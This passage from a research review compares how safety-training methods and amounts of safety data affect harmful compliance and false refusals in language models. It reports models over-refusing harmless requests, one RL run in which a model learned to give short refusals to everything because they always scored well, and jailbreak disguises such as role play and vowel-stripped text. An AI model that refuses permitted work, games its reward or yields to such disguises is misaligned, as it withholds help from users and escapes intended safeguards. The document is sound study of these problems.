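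All four methods perform reasonably well on prompts like those in training, but KTO and ORPO do much worse than the other two on unfamiliar prompts. Testing only on prompts held out from the training set would not have revealed this gap. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO does worst because of its imitation component, which would make it behave more like SFT.

Another experiment used PPO's reward model without further training. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Harmful compliance on DataAdvisor fell only from 91.4% to 88.1%, or to 73.9% when the answers were sampled with more randomness. Training with PPO on the same reward model reduced it to 0.4%. The reward model could evidently guide training towards safe answers, but it couldn't pick a safe answer when all 16 were harmful.

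The false refusal rates are weak evidence of how these models would treat harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one for Christmas Crack (a candy), because all the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. PPO's low rate may also have depended on one setting, its drift penalty. The team tuned this penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They took PPO's other settings from earlier work and describe no comparable tuning for DPO, so either method might do better with more tuning.

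The methods also produced different kinds of refusal. The team checked whether a model that declined a harmful request also explained the risks or offered a safer alternative at least as well as a reference answer did. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, DPO scored 90.0% and PPO 56.9%. DPO's answers were generally longer, which helped its score on this test but made its replies to ordinary questions wordy.

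An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, produced all these labels. Human annotators agreed with it on 98.4% of the harmful compliance labels and all of the false refusal labels, but the answers they checked came from four other models, most of them much larger. On false refusal, a second AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed with at least 98.8% of the labels, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with only about half. The choice of judge made little difference for harmful answers, but using GPT-4o-mini could have led to very different false refusal rates.

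LLaMA-7B is an old model, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The team partly tested this by repeating the experiment, without PPO, on Qwen2, a later model from Alibaba. There KTO beat DPO on all three harmful sets, with harmful compliance of 1.7% against 7.3%, 16.9% against 42.4%, and 15.8% against 42.1%. On LLaMA, DPO had beaten KTO on all three, so which of these two methods was safer depended on the starting model.

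### Imitation against preference training

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared preference training with plain imitation of safe answers, using tests that included harmless prompts that look harmful. They trained three models that had only been pretrained (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B), each in three ways. Plain SFT used 16,000 general examples from Alpaca and 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. Reasoning-augmented SFT used the same prompts but added a chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request was safe. The third method was ORPO, which is a preference method.

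The harmful prompts were 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, in which some requests are direct and most are disguised. The harmless prompts were 250 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified answers as harmful or not, and answers that matched a list of typical refusal phrases counted as refusals.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | False refusals, XSTest |
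|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
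| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did badly. On Llama, it lowered harmful compliance with jailbreak prompts by less than 8 points and raised false refusals by more than 53 points. The model had learned to refuse prompts that sound dangerous, which does little to stop disguised harmful requests and blocks harmless questions such as how to kill time at the airport. The 16,000 general examples in the training mix did not prevent this.

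ORPO beat plain SFT in every column for all three models, although for Gemma the difference in false refusals is within the margin of error. Where both error rates fell, the model had become better at distinguishing risky prompts from safe ones, not just more likely to refuse.

The comparison between ORPO and reasoning is less clear. On Llama, ORPO did better on all three tests. On Gemma, the ORPO model complied with 3.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 38.6% for the model trained with reasoning, but it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts, while the reasoning model refused almost none. The better choice for Gemma therefore depends on which error matters more to the developer. Qwen showed the same trade-off, but the differences were smaller.

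Nguyen and colleagues also looked at which disguises worked. After plain SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to prompts that change the apparent situation, such as role play or a request for an encyclopaedia article. Reasoning and ORPO both reduced this weakness. Qwen resisted such prompts fairly well under all three methods but remained vulnerable to requests in a simple code, such as text with the vowels removed.

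The team studied how the models compute a refusal by swapping internal signals between harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how the first words of the answer changed. The components involved were attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. In Llama after plain SFT, a single attention head had a large effect, and it worked against refusal. Reasoning and ORPO shifted the effect towards the MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs accounted for most of the effect under every method. The team suggests that reliance on attention heads explains the weakness to role play. This fits the pattern, but three models are too few to establish it.

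In the ORPO version of Gemma, researchers pushed the model's internal activations away from the direction associated with refusal. False refusals on XSTest fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal rise in harmful compliance. Some of the model's caution was therefore excessive and could be removed with little loss of safety.

The methods' training data only partly matched. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the team built a separate training set of 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails data. This set seems to contain few or no general instructions. If so, the ORPO models were trained on more safety examples, which also made up a far larger share of their data, and some of ORPO's advantage may come from the amount of safety data.

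The team left out PPO, GRPO and other online methods because these generate new answers and rewards during training, so the methods would no longer have been compared on the same data. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the results apply to how imitation compares with training on preference pairs, not to how RLHF compares with DPO.

### DPO in Hausa and Brazilian Portuguese

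Two small studies in languages other than English seem to contradict each other about DPO. In one, DPO removed most of a model's false refusals without making it less safe. In the other, three attempts at DPO failed to make a model refuse at all.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) translated safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa, a West African language. They corrected 3,000 of the pairs by hand and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first with SFT and then with DPO. The untuned model refused 9.6% of 200 harmless prompts. SFT raised this to 40.5%, and DPO lowered it to 11.0%. Every version refused 100% of the harmful prompts.

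The team concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when, but the other scores suggest that DPO undid the SFT instead of refining it. SFT raised the score for the quality of the model's refusals from 0.021 to 0.238, and after DPO it fell back to 0.023. The helpfulness score after DPO was 0.255, against 0.256 for the untuned model. In the published examples, the DPO model repeats almost the same garbled Hausa as the untuned model, and both answer one simple question in Chinese.

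That is odd, because DPO's reference model was the SFT version, and the objective penalises moving away from it. A fault in loading the SFT weights could produce the same pattern, though the paper doesn't raise the possibility. The perfect safety scores don't help settle whether this happened. The untuned model also got one because, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out, it could hardly write Hausa, and the AI judge counted incoherent text as safe.

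*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the opposite problem. Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, complied with nearly every harmful request before safety training. The first attempt at DPO, on an earlier generation of the model, used pairs from an existing data set and brought no improvement. The second paired refusals with harmful answers the model itself had given. The third, on the current generation, used about 28,400 pairs from other sources and also failed.

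The second attempt had the most surprising result, because it followed the theory in building pairs around the model's own harmful answers. The model did almost perfectly on the usual training measures, ranking nearly every pair correctly with an average margin of 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, and none of the four prompts the team tried from its training set.

The refusals had become several thousand times more probable, but the model still never wrote one. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means the refusals gained only about 10 log-units relative to the harmful answers, which is too little if they started out much less probable. Menezes and colleagues conclude that developers should check what a model writes and not rely on the training margin.

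They then used SFT to train a model on 1,539 examples of refusals, along with harmless and general examples. The model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. SFT trains a model to imitate refusals, which makes them more probable whatever the model would otherwise have said, so it is a more direct way to teach refusal to a model that never refuses.

DPO therefore had to change the models in different ways in the two studies. The Hausa model already refused too much when DPO began, so any move back towards its old behaviour looked like progress. Manacá had almost no refusal behaviour for DPO to strengthen. But starting behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because Janiak's LLaMA model complied with 91.4% of DataAdvisor prompts before training, and DPO cut that to 2.6%. That model was four times larger than Manacá and began with more safe behaviour on other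 prompts, and its training pairs always contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. The second Manacá attempt also ran for only 153 training steps. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a training method can shape both their reasoning about a request and their final answer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for safety training of these models. Their own method, TARS, uses GRPO.

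The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that did not reason before answering. They taught it the reasoning format with SFT on about 3,600 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, keeping this round brief so that the model would still produce varied answers for reinforcement learning to select from. They then trained copies of this model with each method, using the same prompts and roughly equal computing power. The GRPO copy sampled eight answers to each prompt, while the SFT copy imitated eight from DeepSeek-R1.

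The TARS models, trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning, had a better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts than models trained with SFT, DPO, or reinforcement learning without reasoning. The team tested the models with four kinds of automated attack on 400 harmful requests, and with the harmless prompts from XSTest. The team also varied the share of harmful prompts in TARS training from 10% to 90%, which shows how far the mix alone moves a model along the trade-off.

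The methods used the same prompts but different feedback. Under GRPO, OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers to harmful prompts, and a separate reward model scored the answers to harmless ones. The SFT copy learned only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. Part of TARS's success may therefore come from better feedback rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

In early runs of the same method, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The model soon learned to give short refusals, which always scored well. Its reasoning deteriorated, and it began to refuse harmless requests too. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts and a reward for helpfulness fixed much of this. A comparison based on the early runs would have made reinforcement learning look like a cause of over-refusal.

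### How much one method can vary

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied plain GRPO to four reasoning models that all had false refusal rates of 1.2% or below on XSTest. After training, the rates were 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, 2.0% for Qwen3-8B, 6.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and 25.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

The last of these models also had the highest over-refusal rates under two imitation recipes, at 50.0% after DirectRefusal, which trains on flat refusals, and 12.0% after STAR-1, which trains on reasoned answers. That starting model seems prone to over-refusal whichever method a developer uses.

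Chen and colleagues also identify a weakness in GRPO itself. Only differences within a group of answers count, so it learns nothing about safety when all of them are safe or all are harmful. If a model gives a safe answer with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both kinds is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For a model that is safe half the time, this is 99%, but for one that is safe only 1% of the time, it is about 8%. The second model therefore learns nothing from more than nine groups in ten on the prompts where it most needs to improve. In the team's trial runs, about half of the groups contained only harmful answers. If training also rewards variety, as GRPO often does, the model may start giving more varied harmful answers.

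The proposed remedy, Beacon, changes several things at once. It keeps the answers whose scores differ most, adds a safe reference answer for the model to imitate on harmful prompts, uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and applies the drift penalty only to harmless ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, false refusals fell from 25.6% under plain GRPO to 0.4%. Harmful compliance fell from 12.4% to 3.1% on WildJailbreak, but rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.9%, on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The separate rewards probably contributed to the fall in false refusals, but the other changes could have too, and the reference answers are extra data that plain GRPO did not have.

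The two GRPO versions differ by 25 points in false refusals on the same starting model. PPO and DPO often differ by much less. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO's safety rate varied by more than 44 points depending on the preference pairs and starting model, while the best DPO model and the first PPO model were less than half a point apart. Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern on DataAdvisor at the higher randomness setting. DPO's harmful compliance was 2.4% with LLaMA as the starting model and 42.1% with Qwen2, while PPO and DPO differed by less than half a point on LLaMA.

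This does not hold for every pair of methods. On Gemma, ORPO's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak was 41 points lower than plain SFT's, a wider gap than the 18 points between ORPO's best and worst results across the three starting models. Safety can therefore differ a lot between imitation and preference training, and also among DPO's relatives. The evidence that PPO and DPO differ much in safety is weaker when both are trained on suitable data.

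Chance makes small gaps even harder to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice on 256 harmless prompts, with the same hardware and software and no deliberate randomness, 18 of its responses (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. Training a second copy from scratch could add further variation. Janiak and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling the test prompts, which does not capture variation between training runs. Researchers would have to train several models with each method, from the same starting point, to attribute a two-point gap on DataAdvisor to the choice between PPO and DPO.

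## Experiments that vary the amount of safety data

Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO models outperformed their SFT models, but the ORPO models had probably also been trained on more safety examples. Several groups have tried to measure the effect of the examples alone by keeping the training method fixed and varying the amount of safety data.

An experiment can change the *count* of safety examples, their *share* of the training mix, or their *variety*, which is the range of harmful topics they cover and of ways the harmful requests are disguised. A thousand safety examples make up 4.8% of a mix with 20,000 general examples, but only 0.1% of a mix with 900,000. A thousand examples about fraud have less variety than a thousand spread over fraud, drugs and hate speech. Most of the experiments change at least two of these at once.

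### Two experiments from 2023

Meta's Llama 2 team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six variants of the model with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The smallest nonzero amount was therefore about 1,000 examples.

The team scored the answers with its own reward models. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose sharply and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which the team attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

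False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, both on ordinary prompts and on the 210 borderline ones. On ordinary prompts, the rate was only about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on borderline prompts, where the model sometimes refused because of words such as "bomb". Average helpfulness can therefore stay steady while the model refuses more requests like the one for Christmas Crack, because few ordinary prompts resemble them.

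The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about RLHF. First, it reports average scores from reward models that Meta built to train its own chat models, not how often a model complies with harmful requests. Second, it is unclear which training method produced the curve. Meta places the experiment in the RLHF stage but describes the training as two passes of fine-tuning on the pretrained model, which sounds more like imitation.

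Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, worked on a much smaller scale. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite questions that people had written to provoke an AI model into harmful answers as instructions, and write safe replies, mostly refusals. They then added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, and ran SFT on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B with each mix.

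With no safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the team checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 greatly reduced them. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. The other two models showed similar patterns.

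Adding safety examples also made the model treat more harmless prompts as dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples, it did so for more than half of the 50 harmless prompts taken from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training mix had too few examples of harmless requests that sound alarming.

Bianchi and colleagues' model had made much of its progress by 1,000 safety examples, while Meta's safety scores kept improving far beyond that. The two results may be compatible, since 1,000 examples made up nearly 5% of Bianchi and colleagues' training mix but about 0.1% of Meta's. Bianchi and colleagues also tested only direct requests, whereas Meta's safety prompts included adversarial ones, which probably take more data to handle.

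### Where the gains tail off

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the small-scale experiment in finer steps. They trained Llama-2-7B by SFT on examples from the same safety collection, again with 20,000 Alpaca instructions. For each amount of safety data, they drew ten random samples, so their results include margins of error. The table shows harmful compliance on jailbreak prompts from the SALAD-Bench test set.

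| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread evenly over types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With random examples, the first 250 reduced harmful compliance by about 44 percentage points, and the next 750 reduced it by about 7. The later drop was smaller partly because a rate of 8.7% cannot fall by another 20 points, but the proportional reductions also shrank. Going from 50 to 150 examples nearly halved the rate, as did going from 150 to 250, but going from 500 to 1,000 cut it by less than a fifth.

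A likely reason is that refusals are much alike. A few hundred examples are enough to teach the model what a refusal looks like and which obvious requests call for one, and more examples of the same kind change little. The harmful prompts that the model still answers are presumably those it doesn't recognise as harmful, or those disguised in ways unlike anything in the training set.

Longer training can't explain this curve, since adding 1,000 examples to a run of 20,000 lengthens it by only 5%. But the number and share of safety examples rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

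The last column of the table shows the effect of choosing examples more carefully. Pham and colleagues kept only refusals of harmful requests and spread them evenly over the types of harm. This selection was 7 points better than random choice at 150 examples and less than 1 point better at 1,000. Spreading the examples evenly without keeping only refusals helped less, giving 23.4% at 150 examples. At 50, 100 and 250 examples, it was only one or two points better than random choice, which is within the margin of error. The approaches were also bound to converge somewhat, because a sample of 1,000 uses 40% of the collection's 2,483 examples.

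False refusals on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, however the team chose them. A developer using this recipe would get most of the safety benefit from the first few hundred examples, and adding more would increase needless refusals.

### DPO on Llama and Qwen

The models in these SFT experiments started with little or no safety training. Many developers instead want to make a finished chat model safer. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested how much DPO data this takes, using two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and two of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B). Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models with SFT and DPO.

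The team, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, collected 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics and rewrote them in 20 attack styles. The data set, *Egida*, has 61,830 prompts. For each model, the researchers found the training prompts that it answered unsafely and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model. The topics and attack styles in the test set did not appear in training.

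In the paper's detailed results, training on all the pairs lowered harmful compliance by 10 to 30 points, depending on the model and the test. The abstract instead attributes the whole drop to 2,000 samples. For three of the models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The largest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one at cloud prices.

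Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested the effect of variety separately, training models on one, two, four or six groups of topics and on one to twelve attack styles. More variety helped in some cases but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. This is a little surprising, because a model trained on a single attack style might learn only that style. Perhaps these models had already seen many attack styles in their earlier safety training, and the new data mostly reinforced it. The models' remaining weaknesses differed much more between attack styles than between topics, and no single style was a weakness for every model.

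A model's family affected its safety more than its size did. Before the extra training, the larger model in each family was clearly safer. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times as large. The researchers could not explain this. Both families had been trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, both had already been through DPO, and the companies' technical reports describe no difference that would account for the gap.

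Training settings might explain part of the difference between the families, but not all of it. The small models updated after every 8 pairs and the large ones after every 64, so one pass through 1,000 pairs gave Llama-3.1-8B 125 updates and Qwen-2.5-72B about 16, though each of those 16 used ten times the learning rate. But Llama-3.1-70B trained with the same settings as Qwen-2.5-72B and ended up the safest of the four models.

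Llama-3.1-70B was also the most prone to false refusals, which the team measured on OR-Bench by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases. Three of the models stayed fairly stable as the number of pairs grew, but Llama-3.1-70B's false refusal rate began rising after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20% with close to 4,000. Its multiple-choice scores held up, but its written answers matched the reference answers much less closely.

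To test much larger amounts, the team added examples from other collections and trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in the main OR-Bench set and 70% of those in its hardest subset. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusals of harmless prompts did not rise similarly, even with 100,000 pairs. The Llama models learned more quickly to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. However, the team drew the extra examples at random and did not label them by hand, so the content of the data changed along with the amount.

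All the harmful compliance rates in this study depend on an AI judge, Llama Guard 3. Five of the researchers checked it by labelling 1,000 answers from ten models, with three people judging each answer. Excluding answers they marked as uncertain, they agreed with Llama Guard 77.67% of the time and with each other 75.48% of the time. The two rates are similar, but neither is very high. The researchers often disagreed with the judge about misinformation, and some prompts were hard to classify, such as a question about why guns should be banned. Errors on this scale are unlikely to produce a 30-point drop, but they make it hard to say which of two models with rates near 5% is safer.

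### A slower curve on a small model

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, also varied the number of DPO pairs but found no steep early gain. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on between 100 and 63,094 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, drawing once from pairs of every kind and once from only the 5,406 pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance under a jailbreak that discourages refusal, which was 34.9% before training.

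| Pairs | All kinds of pair | Safe against unsafe only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 in the last column) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

Two hundred pairs had almost no effect here, whereas 150 examples had halved harmful compliance in the SFT experiment. This is probably largely because training was so short. The model updated once per 256 pairs and went through the data twice, so it made only about two updates with either 100 or 200 pairs, compared with almost 500 with 63,094 pairs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their curve reflects a fixed training recipe and doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. To isolate it, they would have had to give every version the same number of updates,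 for example by repeating the smaller sets.

DPO's objective could also contribute to the slow start, because a small increase in the refusal's probability may still leave the harmful answer more likely, as seems to have happened with Manacá.

With pairs of every kind, the curve never quite flattens. Each doubling from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs removed about four points, but required twice as many additional pairs as the doubling before. Above 200 pairs, every figure comes from a single training run, so small irregularities, such as the small change between 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, may be due to chance.

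The type of pair mattered as much as the count. Training on 2,000 pairs that contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one worked about as well as training on 40,000 pairs of all kinds. Developers therefore can't apply a count from one data set to another without knowing what the examples contain.

When the 1.5B model reached 0.3%, its false refusals on XSTest rose from an already high 47.6% to 69.2%. The same 5,406 pairs cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance under this jailbreak from 29.7% to zero, while its false refusals fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. Unlike the 1.5B model, Llama had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. More safety data therefore doesn't always increase false refusals, and the effect depends on the model.

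### When more safety data makes a model less safe

In the experiments described so far, adding safety data made models safer, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found a case where adding more made a model less safe. They studied how a safe chat model often becomes less safe when developers fine-tune it on an ordinary task, such as mathematics or translation. A standard remedy is to mix some safety examples into the task data.

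The team used seven tasks and added one safety example per 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. They drew the safety examples at random from one of two public data sets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Task data only | With 1% BeaverTails | With 1% Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
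| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

Both data sets supplied the same number and share of safety examples, but one nearly tripled Llama's harmful compliance and the other cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share for one task, a set of school mathematics problems. As the share of BeaverTails examples grew, the models became less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. Where safety improved, false refusals usually rose as well.

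The researchers blame noisy, low-quality examples in BeaverTails. The data set includes answers labelled unsafe as well as safe ones, so if the random samples included unsafe answers, the models were partly trained to comply. Even its safe answers are often not refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that harmful compliance fell after training on 4,000 BeaverTails examples, but their models had never had safety training, so there was less safe behaviour for the new data to erode. Whatever the exact cause, adding more "safety data" does not necessarily make a model safer.

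### Different curves for different harmful prompts

An average over all harmful prompts may combine curves of different shapes. Tan, Jiang and colleagues, mainly at Alibaba, separated these curves in *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025). They mixed increasing amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples, trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on each mixture, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

The researchers distinguished prompts that are dangerous because of their intent from those that are dangerous because of a fact about something they mention. An insulting or manipulative request belongs to the first group even if it mentions nothing dangerous. The second group includes questions that name something harmful but show no ill will. To recognize the danger, a model needs factual information, for example that diacetylmorphine is heroin, while the similar-sounding acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller.

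Safety on prompts with harmful intent improved quickly and then levelled off. In a later DPO experiment, going beyond about 3,000 such training examples made little further difference. On prompts where recognising the risk requires knowing a harmful fact, safety kept rising as the data grew but never reached a satisfactory level. Tan's team argues that training can readily teach a model how to respond to bad intent, but that the model has to learn each dangerous fact separately. If so, the plateau in the earlier curves may partly reflect the kind of prompts used in those tests. Safety would probably rise more slowly, and for longer, on a test full of obscure drug names than on a test of plainly malicious requests.

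The team also tested ordinary DPO with 20,000 and 60,000 safety examples. The table shows the share of safe answers on 10,000 difficult prompts from the company's search app, and an average score on tests of general ability.

| Model | Safety examples | Safe answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| | 20,000 | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| | 60,000 | 77.6% | 59.8% |
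| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0 | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| | 20,000 | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| | 60,000 | 76.6% | 71.0% |

For Llama, the first 20,000 examples raised safety by 17 points without reducing general ability. The next 40,000 raised safety by less than 7 points and reduced general ability by more than 7. Qwen showed almost the same pattern. The ability tests cover subjects such as mathematics and reading, so the drop does not measure how often the models refuse safe requests. Tan and colleagues describe the models as "over safe", but a model could lose points on such tests by refusing, forgetting, or answering in the wrong format.

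Training on 14,000 examples, mostly of the harmful-fact kind, gave better results, with 90.2% safe answers for Llama and no loss of general ability. But this training also used a DPO objective modified to focus on the most relevant parts of each answer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the better mix of data.

### Why false refusals keep rising

Harmful compliance levels off in many of these experiments, while false refusals often keep climbing. The most likely explanation is that, in most of these experiments, nearly every training prompt that sounds dangerous comes with a refusal or another cautious reply. A model can do well on such data by learning to refuse whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and each additional example strengthens that habit. The general examples don't correct it, because everyday requests rarely mention killing or bombs.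 Adding harmless prompts that sound alarming might correct it, but that would change the content of the data as well as the amount.

The first few hundred safety examples probably make the model both better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse, two quantities that Gupta and Tanwisuth separate. Later examples seem mostly to make it more inclined to refuse. This is an inference from the shape of the curves, since few of the studies report both harmful compliance and false refusals at every amount of data. Guan and colleagues, for instance, report harmful compliance for ten training-set sizes but false refusals only for their main models.

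The amount of safety data at which false refusals rise sharply also varies widely. LLaMA-7B had reached that point by 2,000 SFT examples and Llama-3.1-70B reached it with somewhat more than 2,000 DPO pairs, but Qwen-2.5-72B had not reached it even with 100,000. These results therefore don't establish a general safe limit.

### Count, share, variety and method

The table lists what each group changed. In the two studies that used only safety pairs, the share of safety data was always 100%, so only the number of pairs varied.

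| Study | Training | Safety examples | Share of the mix | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 team | Fine-tuning, possibly with RLHF | 0 to about 100,000 | Rose with count, to 10% | Not varied separately |
| Bianchi and colleagues | SFT | 0 to 2,000 | Rose with count, to 9% | Not varied separately |
| Pham and colleagues | SFT | 0 to 1,000 | Rose with count, to 5% | Varied at each count |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | DPO | 0 to 6,410, then up to 100,000 | Always 100% | Topics and attack styles varied |
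| Guan and colleagues | DPO | 100 to 63,094 | Always 100% | Not varied separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | SFT | From about 70 upwards | Rose with count, from 1% | Two data sets compared |
| Tan and colleagues | DPO | 0 to at least 100,000 | Rose with count | Types of harmful prompt varied |

None of these groups kept the number of safety examples fixed while varying the amount of general data, so it is unknown whether the few hundred examples that greatly changed a model's behavior in a mix of 20,000 would do the same in a mix of a million. This matters to companies, whose training mixes can be far larger than those in most of these experiments. If the effect depends on the number of safety examples, a small set would be enough for any model, but if it depends on their share of the mix, companies would have to add safety data as the mix grows.

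In the two studies that varied both, the variety of safety examples seems to matter less than their number, at least once a model has been trained on a few hundred. But both studies tested a limited range. Even a random sample from an existing safety collection covers many kinds of harm, and the DPO study started from models that already refused most harmful requests.

None of these groups compared RLHF with DPO across different amounts of safety data. Tan and colleagues came closest. They compared PPO, DPO and two other methods using 14,000 safety examples, but varied the number of examples only for DPO. Their results can show which method did better with 14,000 examples and how the amount of data affects DPO, but not whether PPO would need more or less data than DPO.

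Shi and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that RLHF's advantage should be largest when preference pairs are scarce. They did not measure refusals, but if the same pattern holds there, PPO could clearly outperform DPO with 1,000 pairs and perform no differently with 50,000.

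## Experiments that vary the content of the safety data or the starting model

Zhang and colleagues found that the same number of safety examples could make a chat model safer or less safe, depending on which data set they came from. Several other groups have deliberately changed the content of the safety examples, and two have changed the text used in pretraining, before the model is trained to refuse requests.

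### Who wrote the preference pairs

A common shortcut for building DPO pairs is to take the preferred answer from a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rejected one from the model being trained. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this works badly for safety.

The researchers started with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then trained copies with DPO on 10,000 pairs, keeping the same SafeRLHF prompts and changing only the answers. In some versions, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. In others, the team assumed that an outside answer was better than the model's own. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 100 harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

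| Answers in the pairs | How the team chose the preferred answer | Harmful compliance, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Pool of 11 models, some much larger | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Pool of six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs | Human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| GPT-4o's and the model's own | Always GPT-4o's | 54% | 30–66% |
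| A larger model's and the model's own | Always the larger model's | 55% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred answer and the model's own | Always SafeRLHF's | 57% | 31–69% |

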